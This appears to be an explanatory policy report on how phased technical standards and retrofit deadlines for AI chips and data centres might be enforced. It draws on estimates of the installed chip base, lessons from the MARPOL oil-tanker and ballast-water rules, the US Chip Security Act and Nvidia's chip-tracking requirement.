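# Phased standards and retrofit deadlines for AI chips and data centres: how compliance could be enforced

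## What would the standards apply to, and why regulate hardware?

A technical standard for AI hardware is a requirement that a chip, or the data centre that houses it, must meet before anyone may sell, install or keep running it. Several research groups have proposed that states agree on such standards, because the most capable AI systems depend on very large numbers of specialised chips. No such agreement exists yet, and no international body keeps a register of where the chips are. The closest existing measures are national export controls, which a government imposes on its own exporters and, with mixed success, on anyone who resells their goods.

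### From the chip to the data centre

The basic unit is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind; Google designs its own, the TPU. An ordinary processor works through a varied list of instructions a few at a time. An accelerator does one narrow thing, mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, thousands of times in parallel, and that happens to be nearly all a neural network needs. AI developers keep fleets of these chips for research, for training new models and for running the finished ones, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains. (Epoch AI is a research group, and its estimates are a main public source on how much AI hardware exists.)

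A server is a single computer that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Nvidia's standard server for the H100, its leading chip of 2023, holds eight. Operators stack servers in racks, and a cluster is a set of servers wired together tightly enough to work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce agreements on AI, estimate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container, while 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts and need large chiller plants. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee belonging to the developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

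A rough calculation shows why developers need so many chips. One of the draft agreements in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a well-run cluster might get 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 800 years, to finish a run at the cap. Ten thousand chips would need about a month if the work divided perfectly.

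Training doesn't divide perfectly across chips, because it adjusts one shared set of numbers over and over, and the chips have to exchange results continually. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers pack the chips close together on fast networks. Training at the frontier is therefore a large physical undertaking, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) confines its analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months. A rule drawn at that scale would not apply to a university laboratory with a few dozen GPUs.

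### How much of it exists, and who has it

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of total computing power, so analysts use H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines this figure as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications rather than their measured performance, and it ignores memory and networking, which can matter as much as raw speed.

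The installed base is all the accelerators in use or in storage at a given date. The usual figure for the end of 2025 is 20.2 million, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI. They describe it as a number of chips, but it matches Epoch's total in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity, so the number of physical chips must be different. The difference can be large. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip firm Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in one quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. The physical count matters for retrofit deadlines because technicians and inspectors work on individual chips.

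Not all of this compute was running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts operational capacity at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to go from sale to service, and about 12 million if they take six. Several million more were presumably in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished data halls.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to a particular owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and Epoch had identified sites holding only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. It had looked only for large facilities, using public documents and satellite images,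 so a government with the power to demand answers would do better.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a newer, higher figure for capacity at known locations. By July 2026, Epoch's list had grown to more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed capacity. That share implies a world total of about 44 million, but extending Epoch's sales figures at their recent rate of growth gives closer to 30 million for mid-2026. The difference may arise because the list includes sites still under construction. Under either total, most of the world's AI capacity was at sites that nobody had publicly located.

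These figures are all estimates with wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract retired chips. The upper bound of its 90% intervals is typically about twice the lower bound.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the installed base at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter and Chinese companies just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The US government could therefore, in principle, reach about 70% of the installed base through five companies, including any part of it located abroad.

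The Chinese share is the least certain number here. Epoch leaves out smuggled chips, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The newsletter says this figure is probably accurate to within a factor of ten and that nobody can know it precisely.

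The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and both rented nearly all of this capacity from cloud companies. A duty to modify chips would therefore fall on a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, while a duty about what the chips compute would also have to cover the customer. As for location, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

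The stock is also growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, apply that pace to a starting point of 20 million and get about 200 million by the end of 2028. This projection could easily be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, most of the equipment that a standard would govern in 2029 does not exist yet.

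### Why regulators look at hardware

A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers set by training. Both the weights and the code can be copied and sent across a border in an afternoon. An accelerator is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time. It needs electricity and cooling, its sale is recorded on an invoice, and it comes from a supply chain in which a handful of firms control the hardest steps. Governments have long experience of counting and taxing such goods and stopping them at borders.

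Regulating hardware can also help a regulator enforce other rules about AI. Baker and colleagues point out that checking compliance with most rules a regulator might want to enforce requires establishing which models, data and code somebody used. Chips have to process all of these, so a trustworthy record of what the chips did would provide much of that information.

Hardware is an imperfect target for regulation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operational AI capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to uses such as choosing advertisements, serving smaller developers and generating images, and a requirement on every chip would apply to all of them. This objection is about cost, and a compute threshold (an amount of capacity or training computation below which a rule does not apply)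 partly addresses it.

Falling hardware requirements are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, and that new training methods work with slower links between chips, so scattered or consumer-grade hardware may become usable for work that now requires a purpose-built cluster. A standard phased in over ten years could take effect after the scale it was written for has stopped mattering. Even a perfectly enforced hardware rule establishes only a technical fact. Baker and colleagues state that showing a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations does not establish whether the model is safe.

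### What a rule can demand

Proposals in this area mix three distinct kinds of rule: what equipment must contain, where it may be, and what it may be used for or by whom. A rule on contents might require every accelerator to carry a tamper-resistant identity key, while a rule on location might ban shipping accelerators to a particular country. Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule on use, which would require developers to test whether a new frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it at scale.

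One regulation can combine criteria based on location, users and computing capacity. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule described in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five named countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. It also requires a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of capacity. Existing providers got ninety days to obtain their licences. As ChinaTalk describes it, the rule doesn't require anyone to change the chips themselves.

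That difference matters for deadlines because only a rule about contents forces an owner to alter or replace a machine that already works. An owner can comply with a location rule by moving the equipment, and with a rule on use by stopping the use. Contents rules often also help enforce the other two, since a chip that can prove its identity makes it much easier to check claims about its location or workload.

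Suppose a group of states agrees that every accelerator must be capable of attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity and the state of its software. From January 2028 manufacturers may sell only chips that can do this, and owners of older chips have until January 2030 to retrofit them, which means modifying them to comply. This is a phased standard because it takes effect in stages, first for new equipment and later for existing equipment. Owners could retrofit some older chips by installing new firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components. On others, a technician might have to attach a separate monitoring device.

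Some chips will be impossible to bring up to standard. The states must then either make owners switch them off or exempt them, temporarily or permanently. Such an exemption is called grandfathering. A permanent one would leave a great deal of usable hardware outside the rules, unless age or breakdown removed it. Because the stock is growing rapidly, everything sold by the end of 2025 would be only about a tenth of it three years later, on the projection above, but that hardware has more than eleven times the capacity OpenAI was using for all its work in December 2025.

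In February 2030 an inspector visits a data centre that has declared 10,000 accelerators, requests a signed reply from each, and receives 9,600. This is verification, which means finding out whether the owner has followed the rule. Enforcement means penalising violations or making them impossible. It could be a fine for the 400 chips that did not reply, a halt to deliveries of new ones, or a design that makes a chip stop working when its permit expires. The last option combines checking and punishing in one device. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such mechanisms, for example by requiring several parties to approve any action against an owner.

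### Three tasks for any regime

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to be used to break the agreement has to be under control. They derive three tasks from this principle, which fit a phased standard closely.

The regime has to cover existing chips. Most would be declared when a state joins, and the regime would then have to search for any that owners had failed to declare. It has to track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. It also has to check the chips it covers, so that declared facilities are not secretly used for something forbidden. Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly, into uses of computing that an owner declares and uses that an owner might conceal, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

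Koopmanschap and Barten judge that checking known chips and tracking new ones both remain workable as the compute threshold falls, because each chip is followed individually and few firms make them. Finding undeclared chips, however, gets steadily harder, since small sites look like ordinary buildings. Yet the eight proposals they survey give most attention to checking chips already under control. Their judgement covers only technical feasibility and sets aside law, commerce and sovereignty, any of which may stop a regime well before technical limits do.

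The order in which states take up the tasks also matters. Once every new chip enters a monitored site, the undeclared stock stops growing, and the search for it can be done once, when a state joins, rather than continually. Until then, the stock keeps growing. By Epoch AI's figures, manufacturers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, close to the 4.5 million that nobody had traced to a particular company by the end of that year.

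## What do shipping treaties show about equipment standards and retrofit deadlines?

No international agreement has yet required the owners of AI chips to modify them by a set date, but shipowners have faced such deadlines several times under treaties that states negotiate at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Like large computing installations, ships are expensive, mostly privately owned and hard to monitor in use, and the treaties are old enough for their results to be assessed. The most instructive is MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, because it applied two kinds of rule to the same pollution at the same time.

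### Two rules for one kind of pollution

A tanker that has delivered its cargo takes on water as ballast to keep it stable on the way back. Until the 1950s, crews pumped sea water into some of the empty cargo tanks, washed out the others with it, and emptied the oily mixture into the sea before reaching port. The oil clinging to the tanks was only about 0.4% of the cargo, according to Ronald Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), but that came to 400 tons a voyage on an average tanker, and the world's tankers were releasing a million tons or more a year.

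MARPOL first limited what a captain could discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, ballast water had to be clean enough to leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole ballast voyage. A tanker that carries 100,000 tons and has 400 tons of oil clinging to its tanks could therefore release less than 7 tons per voyage. Mitchell judges that full compliance would have ended nearly all oil pollution from tankers.

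The treaty also required changes to ships. Segregated ballast tanks carry only water, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of sea water, which leaves less oil behind. The requirements depended on when a ship was built. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two technologies, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built after 1982 needed both. Owners had to modify existing tankers over 40,000 deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry), according to IMO's *MARPOL* (1998), a history of the convention. For an interim period, some owners could reserve a few cargo tanks for ballast water alone instead of adding new tanks.

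Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. By Mitchell's figures, segregated tanks cost about $5 million per tanker and added $1,500 to the cost of every voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the oil under the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage. The industry argued that the discharge limits would protect the sea just as well for less money. States still accepted the equipment rules, largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

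In *Regime design matters* (1994), Mitchell found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, although cost alone would have led owners to do the opposite. The people bound by each set of rules had a strong economic reason to cheat, and both sets applied to the same countries over the same years. Differences in how law-abiding states are, or changes over time, therefore can't easily explain the gap, and Mitchell attributes it to how the rules were designed.

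Complying with the limit saves $17,000 worth of oil a voyage, but the saving goes to whoever owns the oil. An independent shipowner carrying someone else's cargo therefore had much less reason to comply. Oil companies, as cargo owners, were especially keen on the limit for the whole voyage because it would force independent owners to keep oil they would otherwise dump.

### Why owners complied with the costlier rule

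A captain could break the discharge limits on any ballast voyage, hundreds of miles from a witness. To break the equipment rule, an owner had to take delivery of a ship without the right tanks or leave an old one unmodified, and either violation needed the help or silence of other people. A shipyard would have to build the non-compliant ship, and a classification society, a private body that surveys ships against technical standards, would have to pass it. Mitchell's abstract attributes the equipment rules' success partly to the fact that they prevented violations, which the discharge limits could only deter, and cost governments less because they built on existing infrastructure.

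Violations were also easier to detect, because any port in the world could check a tanker for segregated tanks. Enforcing the first two discharge limits took aircraft and naval patrols, which had to find a slick and tie it to a ship. The limit for the whole voyage could be checked by inspectors at the loading terminal. Some oil always clings to the tanks, so a tanker that arrived with clean ones had almost certainly dumped the residue. But the terminals were in oil-exporting countries, whose governments had little reason to use this test. According to IMO's history, several important exporters still hadn't ratified MARPOL by 1998, perhaps because they would have had to pay for facilities to receive oily waste.

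The penalties also differed. Only a tanker's flag state, the country where its owner had registered it, could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. A port that found a ship without the required equipment could detain it until it no longer threatened the marine environment. Detention costs the owner money from the first day, and the port state can impose it without the flag state's courts.

IMO learned much the same lesson with chemical tankers. MARPOL's original rules required crews to calculate how much residue was left in each tank, then work out a safe speed and discharge rate. On a ship carrying many different chemicals, this could occupy one crew member almost full-time. IMO's history reports that trials in the early 1980s found few means of control, so compliance "depended entirely upon the willingness of the crew". In 1985 IMO therefore changed the rules to require pumps and pipes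 that leave no more than a specified amount of residue. New ships had to have them from July 1986, and older ships had to meet separate limits.

Mitchell's comparison is about as good as evidence on treaties gets, but the equipment rules were easier to check, harder to break and backed by a better penalty all at once, so it can't show how much each advantage mattered. Perhaps a discharge limit backed by detention would have worked nearly as well. The compliance rate for discharge limits is also less reliable than the rate for equipment rules, because anyone can count ballast tanks but a successful illegal discharge leaves no record. And a rule's design doesn't explain why states adopted it. Mitchell's earlier paper, *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), gives much of the credit for the stronger regime to the United States, which replaced Britain as leader and had far more power and a much stronger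 commitment to the environment.

Oil pollution from shipping fell from 1.47 million tons in 1981 to 568,800 tons in 1989, according to American estimates cited in IMO's history. Tank washings from oil tankers accounted for 700,000 tons of the 1981 figure, while all tanker operations accounted for only 158,000 tons of the 1989 figure. Some of this improvement came from a practice called "load on top" rather than from new tanks. Crews let oil and water separate, pumped out the water and loaded the next cargo onto the remaining oil. Many had adopted the practice because it saved oil and raised profits.

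The equipment also did not end illegal dumping. An OECD paper from the early 2000s estimates that ships' routine operations illegally discharged more than eight times as much oil each year as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled, or very roughly 280,000 tons. Segregated tanks keep oil out of ballast water, but they do nothing about oily waste from the engine rooms of tankers or other ships.

### The single-hull phase-out

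Segregated tanks were meant mainly to reduce routine pollution, while double hulls put a second skin between the cargo and the sea to reduce spills in accidents. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the United States passed a law in 1990 requiring double hulls on all tankers that call at its ports. It then pressed IMO for a worldwide rule, which states adopted in March 1992 as an amendment to MARPOL.

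New tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more ordered after 6 July 1993 had to have a double hull or an approved alternative. Under a separate programme that began in 1995, owners of existing tankers had to convert them or take them out of service by a set age of no more than 30 years. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* says the timetable was long because shipyard capacity was limited and converting the whole fleet at once would have caused "immense disruption to world trade and industry". A Council of the EU paper (2001) says the youngest single-hull tankers could have sailed until 2026 under this schedule.

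Owners could retrofit or retire their tankers, but IMO expected many to scrap older ones because upgrading them to the new standard would cost too much. It recommended that governments help develop scrapping facilities around the world. *Reshaping the tanker industry*, in *Oil & Gas Journal*, describes how many owners have responded similarly to recent energy-efficiency rules, by modifying their ships, sailing them more slowly or retiring older ones early.

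Two accidents then brought the deadlines forward. The tanker *Erika* sank off France in December 1999, and investigators from France and Malta blamed age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys. The ship had been through a system of surveys meant to catch such problems, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on certifiers. In April 2001 IMO set final dates of 2007 for the oldest category of tanker and 2015 for the rest. This schedule probably took legal effect on 1 September 2002, the date given in the Council's 2001 paper. IMO's own pages give 1 September 2003, but the earlier date falls 16 months after adoption, the same interval as for the next set of amendments.

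The *Prestige* broke up off Spain in November 2002. Steamship Mutual's *Single Hull Tanker Phase Out* (2003) recounts that the fifteen members of the European Union took the matter to IMO in April 2003. Meanwhile, they passed their own law. According to a European Parliament summary (2003), from 21 October 2003 single-hull tankers could not carry heavy grades of oil to or from EU ports, and the ports would no longer admit any single-hull tanker more than 23 years old. In December, IMO moved the final date for the oldest category from 2007 to 2005, and for the others from 2015 to 2010, according to Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003). These amendments took effect on 5 April 2005.

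Earlier deadlines could severely affect individual owners. Someone who took delivery of a single-hull tanker in 1995 could at first expect to run it until 2025. After the *Erika*, the limit became 2015. After the *Prestige*, it became 2010, when the ship would be 15 years old. IMO's *Tanker safety* gives the final timetable, which was staggered by year of delivery. Most single-hull tankers delivered in 1980 or 1981 had to be phased out by 2007, and those delivered in 1983 by 2009. This spread the phase-out over several years, but everything delivered from 1984 onward still had the same 2010 deadline.

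A flag state could let a younger tanker continue past 2010 if the ship passed a structural assessment, but not beyond 2015 or its 25th year, whichever came first. Governments could also exempt some tankers carrying heavy oil. To guard against leniency, the treaty allowed other states to refuse those ships entry to their ports.

The phase-out could also have made tankers scarce. While IMO was discussing the first acceleration, Japan's transport ministry estimated that the acceleration might create extra demand for 30 million deadweight tons of new tankers in 2003 and another 80 million in 2008 or 2010. Marine Link reported the estimate and expected higher freight rates in the meantime.

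### The ballast-water deadlines

Even clean ballast water carries living organisms from one sea to another, and some become invasive. States adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004, but it entered into force only in September 2017. It sets two standards. The weaker, D-1, requires ships to exchange their ballast water at sea. The stricter, D-2, limits how many living organisms the discharged water may contain, and most ships can meet it only by installing a treatment system.

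New ships have had to meet the D-2 ballast water standard since 8 September 2017. For existing ships, IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention* describes a timetable tied to the survey for renewing a ship's oil pollution certificate, which owners already had to undergo. The certificate lasts five years and ships renew it at different times, so each ship had its own deadline and the work was spread over five years without anyone having to decide the order.

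The deadline for fitting older ships with ballast water systems slipped by two years. The insurer Maritime Mutual explains in *Ballast Water Convention* that the original plan was to have all ships built before 2017 retrofitted by 2022, but the final date became 8 September 2024. That date follows from the rule, described by the law firm Thommessen, that owners had to install a system by their first renewal survey after 8 September 2019. Five years from that day runs to September 2024.

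*Ballast Water Management Convention amendments enter into force*, published by IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, shows that states adopted the amendments containing the 2024 deadline in April 2018. PortNews reports that they took effect on 13 October 2019, still before the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic therefore cannot have been the main cause of the delay, although Maritime Mutual believes it was, because of shortages of approved equipment and shipyard capacity. Those shortages may well have been real, and the pandemic can only have made them worse. The same amendments made IMO's code for approving treatment systems mandatory, which suggests that states were still settling what counted as adequate equipment while owners were supposed to be buying it. A system cost between $1 million and $5 million per ship, by an industry estimate that Maritime Mutual cites, so owners had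 good reason to wait until it was clear which systems would pass. As the 2024 deadline approached, a significant number of ships still had no certificate of compliance.

Installing the equipment didn't guarantee clean water either. Marine Link describes a study of 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all met the limits for microbes and for organisms smaller than 50 micrometres, but almost half of the samples broke the limit for larger organisms, which is ten living organisms per cubic metre. Some of these failures probably didn't involve cheating. Winchester (2024), in *Ballast Water Management*, notes that muddy water can temporarily disable an approved system that the crew has installed, maintained and operated correctly. A ship in a muddy port may have to bypass its system to load or unload at all.

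### How far the lesson applies to chips

The case for regulating equipment rather than conduct looks, if anything, stronger for AI chips than for tankers. A developer can break a rule on training at any time, inside a building, without leaving a visible trace like an oil slick. A rule on what a chip contains applies when a manufacturer designs and sells it, and far fewer firms design advanced chips than build ships. Any rule that relies on developers to count and report their own training operations would also require calculations, like those that chemical tankers' crews could not manage.

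MARPOL shows how equipment standards can start to work before a treaty is in force. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia, which together had less than 1% of the world's merchant fleet, had ratified the 1973 convention, and it didn't take legal effect until October 1983. But the 1973 and 1978 texts defined a "new ship" by fixed dates, and according to IMO's history, tankers built after those dates already complied when the treaty took effect. Owners had some reason to expect the rules to become binding, because the United States had made clear that it would legislate. A chip agreement could likewise fix a manufacturing date, so that slow ratification wouldn't add years of non-compliant chips to the stock. This would work only if chip makers expected the rule to take effect, so in practice a state with a large market would have to commit early.

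Shipping treaties' timetables are much too long for chips. The single-hull phase-out ran for 23 years, from the 1992 amendment to the last extensions in 2015, and the ballast-water convention took 20 years from adoption to final deadline. Owners replace accelerators within years rather than decades, so most chips awaiting retrofit would be gone before such a deadline. Fast turnover and rapid growth also make the rule for new equipment much more powerful, since new chips would soon make up most of the stock. Such a rule would probably also meet resistance sooner than it did in shipping, because chip buyers have no surplus to rely on. Shipping states accepted segregated tanks for large new tankers in 1973 partly because the existing fleet could meet demand for another decade, which delayed the cost.

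Both retrofit programmes ran short of places and equipment to do the work, and a chip standard could too. A firmware update might be limited by how quickly the manufacturer can write and test it, while an added device would be limited by the supply of approved devices and of technicians to fit them. The ballast-water case suggests approving the equipment before the compliance period starts. Where owners have to replace chips, the limit is chip production, and a deadline would raise the price of computing, much as observers expected the tanker phase-out to raise freight rates. Higher prices would make old, non-compliant chips more valuable to anyone willing to hide them. An opinion piece in The Maritime Executive describes a legal version of this in shipping, where strong markets encourage owners to keep ships past the age when they might have been recycled.

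The comparison between tankers and AI chips is weakest on movement. A tanker earns money only by visiting ports, many of them in countries that suffer from its pollution, and those countries can inspect it there under port state control (the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they visit). An AI chip can spend its whole working life in one building, in a state that may have the strongest interest in protecting its owner. MARPOL lets a government exempt tankers carrying heavy oil, and floating storage units, if they never leave its own waters. A chip in a data centre is more like a floating storage unit than a tanker at sea, so an equivalent exemption in a chip agreement would cover most installed chips. The ballast-water timetable may be a better model than port inspection, because it tied the deadline to a certificate that lapses unless the owner renews it. A data centre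 could hold such a certificate without its chips moving, although someone would still need the right to enter the building.

The motives for cheating also differ. Tanker owners cheated to save money, and losing a few weeks' trade cost them more than the savings Mitchell estimated. A government that believes a hidden cluster would give it a military advantage might accept far larger losses, and the MARPOL record contains no test of an equipment rule against such a government.

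The two marine technologies differ in how much they depend on the crew. Segregated tanks are mostly steel and pipework, and ballast stays clean unless somebody deliberately puts it in a cargo tank. A treatment system has to work every time the ship discharges, and the evidence from those 228 ships suggests that it often doesn't. Proposed chip mechanisms vary in the same way. A chip that stops working when its permit expires is closer to a segregated tank, because the owner gains nothing by neglecting it. A monitoring device attached to a server is closer to a treatment system, since it helps only while it is connected, working and receiving genuine data. An inspector who confirmed only that every server in a data centre had such a device wouldn't know whether the devices worked, just as a port official who reads a ship's ballast-water certificate without sampling the water doesn't know whether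 the treatment system works.

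## Which laws and company rules already set requirements and deadlines?

No major country appears to require owners of AI chips to modify them by a set date. Most existing rules take effect when someone sells or ships the hardware. The United States requires export licences for advanced chips, and Congress is close to adding a tracking requirement for chips sent abroad. Nvidia has already announced a tracking requirement for some of its customers. The closest existing rule to a retrofit deadline is in a German law on data centre energy efficiency.

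### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect when exported AI chips end up somewhere they may not legally go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

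On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the Act to the final defence package, people close to the talks told the reporter Maggie Eastland. They described the changes to the text as minimal. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, so none of the Act's deadlines had started to run.

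The most recent full text of the Act is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposal of 28 June 2026 to add the Act to the House defence bill. The Act covers chips and servers in the main export-control categories for advanced computing if they were designed or marketed for data centres. It does not cover ordinary processors, network switches or any chip in the United States, where most of the world's AI capacity is located.

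Commerce could accept several kinds of proof that a chip has not strayed:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic declarations by an American or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all its chips
- "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server times a chip's reply to bound its distance
- any other method that gives "significant confidence"

The company declarations that the Act calls "attestations" are written statements by people and involve no secret key inside a chip. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company, so a US-headquartered cloud company might only have to sign a declaration, while a little-known reseller might have to install ping-based software.

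Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to require, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and a year to issue the final rule. If the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026, those deadlines fall in July, September and December 2027. As introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, the bill allowed only 180 days and required location verification on every covered chip.

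Commerce would have to consider whether to strengthen the mechanisms within two years of enactment, and then once a year for three years. Each review would include an estimate of the cost of defeating them on a large scale. Within two years of finishing a review, Commerce could require stronger mechanisms on newly exported chips, but would not have to. The first upgrade could therefore arrive as late as the end of 2030.

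The Act effectively grandfathers chips that are already abroad, because its requirement applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A company that installed a chip in Malaysia in 2025 and kept using it there would not have to do anything. If it sold the chip to another Malaysian firm in 2029, the requirement would apply. Commerce could also check and record the owner and location of any exported chip, which appears to include older chips, but the Act sets no date for retrofitting them.

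This gap could be large. If sales keep doubling every nine months from the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, manufacturers will sell about another 100 million by the end of 2027. About 18% of recent capacity has gone to countries other than the United States and China. At that share, those countries would receive about 19 million H100-equivalents before the final rule was due, nearly as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The number could be lower, since growth may well slow and Commerce could act before its deadline.

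Under the bill's June text, the final rule "may" require companies to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Commerce would decide whether to include this duty, although a Reuters summary in The Standard describes notification as a requirement of the bill.

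A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison. The duties would fall on the companies that design and export the chips. Factories that only make chips to other firms' designs would be exempt.

The Act may not be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, geofencing, which would stop it working outside a permitted area, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This is narrower than a ban, because a separate clause preserves any powers Commerce has under other laws. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that verification under the Act could show that a chip had been diverted but would not disable it. The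 same article reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to check its licence before connecting.

### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, before the vote, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where they are. The results would be available for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small fraction of the installed base, probably around 1%.

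Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance. It confirmed then that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could be used against smuggling. According to Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia did not name the providers affected, but Moran suggests they could include IREN of Australia and Nebius of the Netherlands. Both companies' shares rose about 9% after the announcement, so investors seem not to have expected a large burden.

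Because Fleet Intelligence is software, Nvidia can presumably ask customers to run it on chips they already own, including equipment the Act doesn't cover. But Nvidia wrote this requirement itself, under heavy pressure from Congress, and could relax it when the pressure eases. Its natural sanction is to stop supplying a customer, but then it would lose a sale. That incentive makes Nvidia a doubtful substitute for a regulator, although it knows better than anyone which chips it has sold to whom.

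### The dispute over mandatory tracking

The bill's supporters point to a common smuggling method in which a shell company buys chips legally in a third country, relabels them and ships them on to China. In its *Action Alert* (2026), FDD Action urged members of Congress to back the Act as a way to detect and prevent this. The sponsors also make a commercial argument. The Senate version contains a finding that better detection would allow more flexible export controls, so that more partner countries could receive larger shipments faster. The June text includes a request that Commerce recommend looser controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. Six companies that track sensitive shipments, and might hope to sell some of the tracking, made a similar case in a letter described in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

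The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip makers' trade group, which includes Nvidia, replied in March 2026 that the proposed mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

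Foster's account matters less now that Nvidia requires location checks for some customers. A chip can evidently report roughly where it is. But "untested" still seems a fair description of how reliable that report is when the chip's owner is trying to falsify it, at least for tens of thousands of chips whose owners have millions of dollars at stake.

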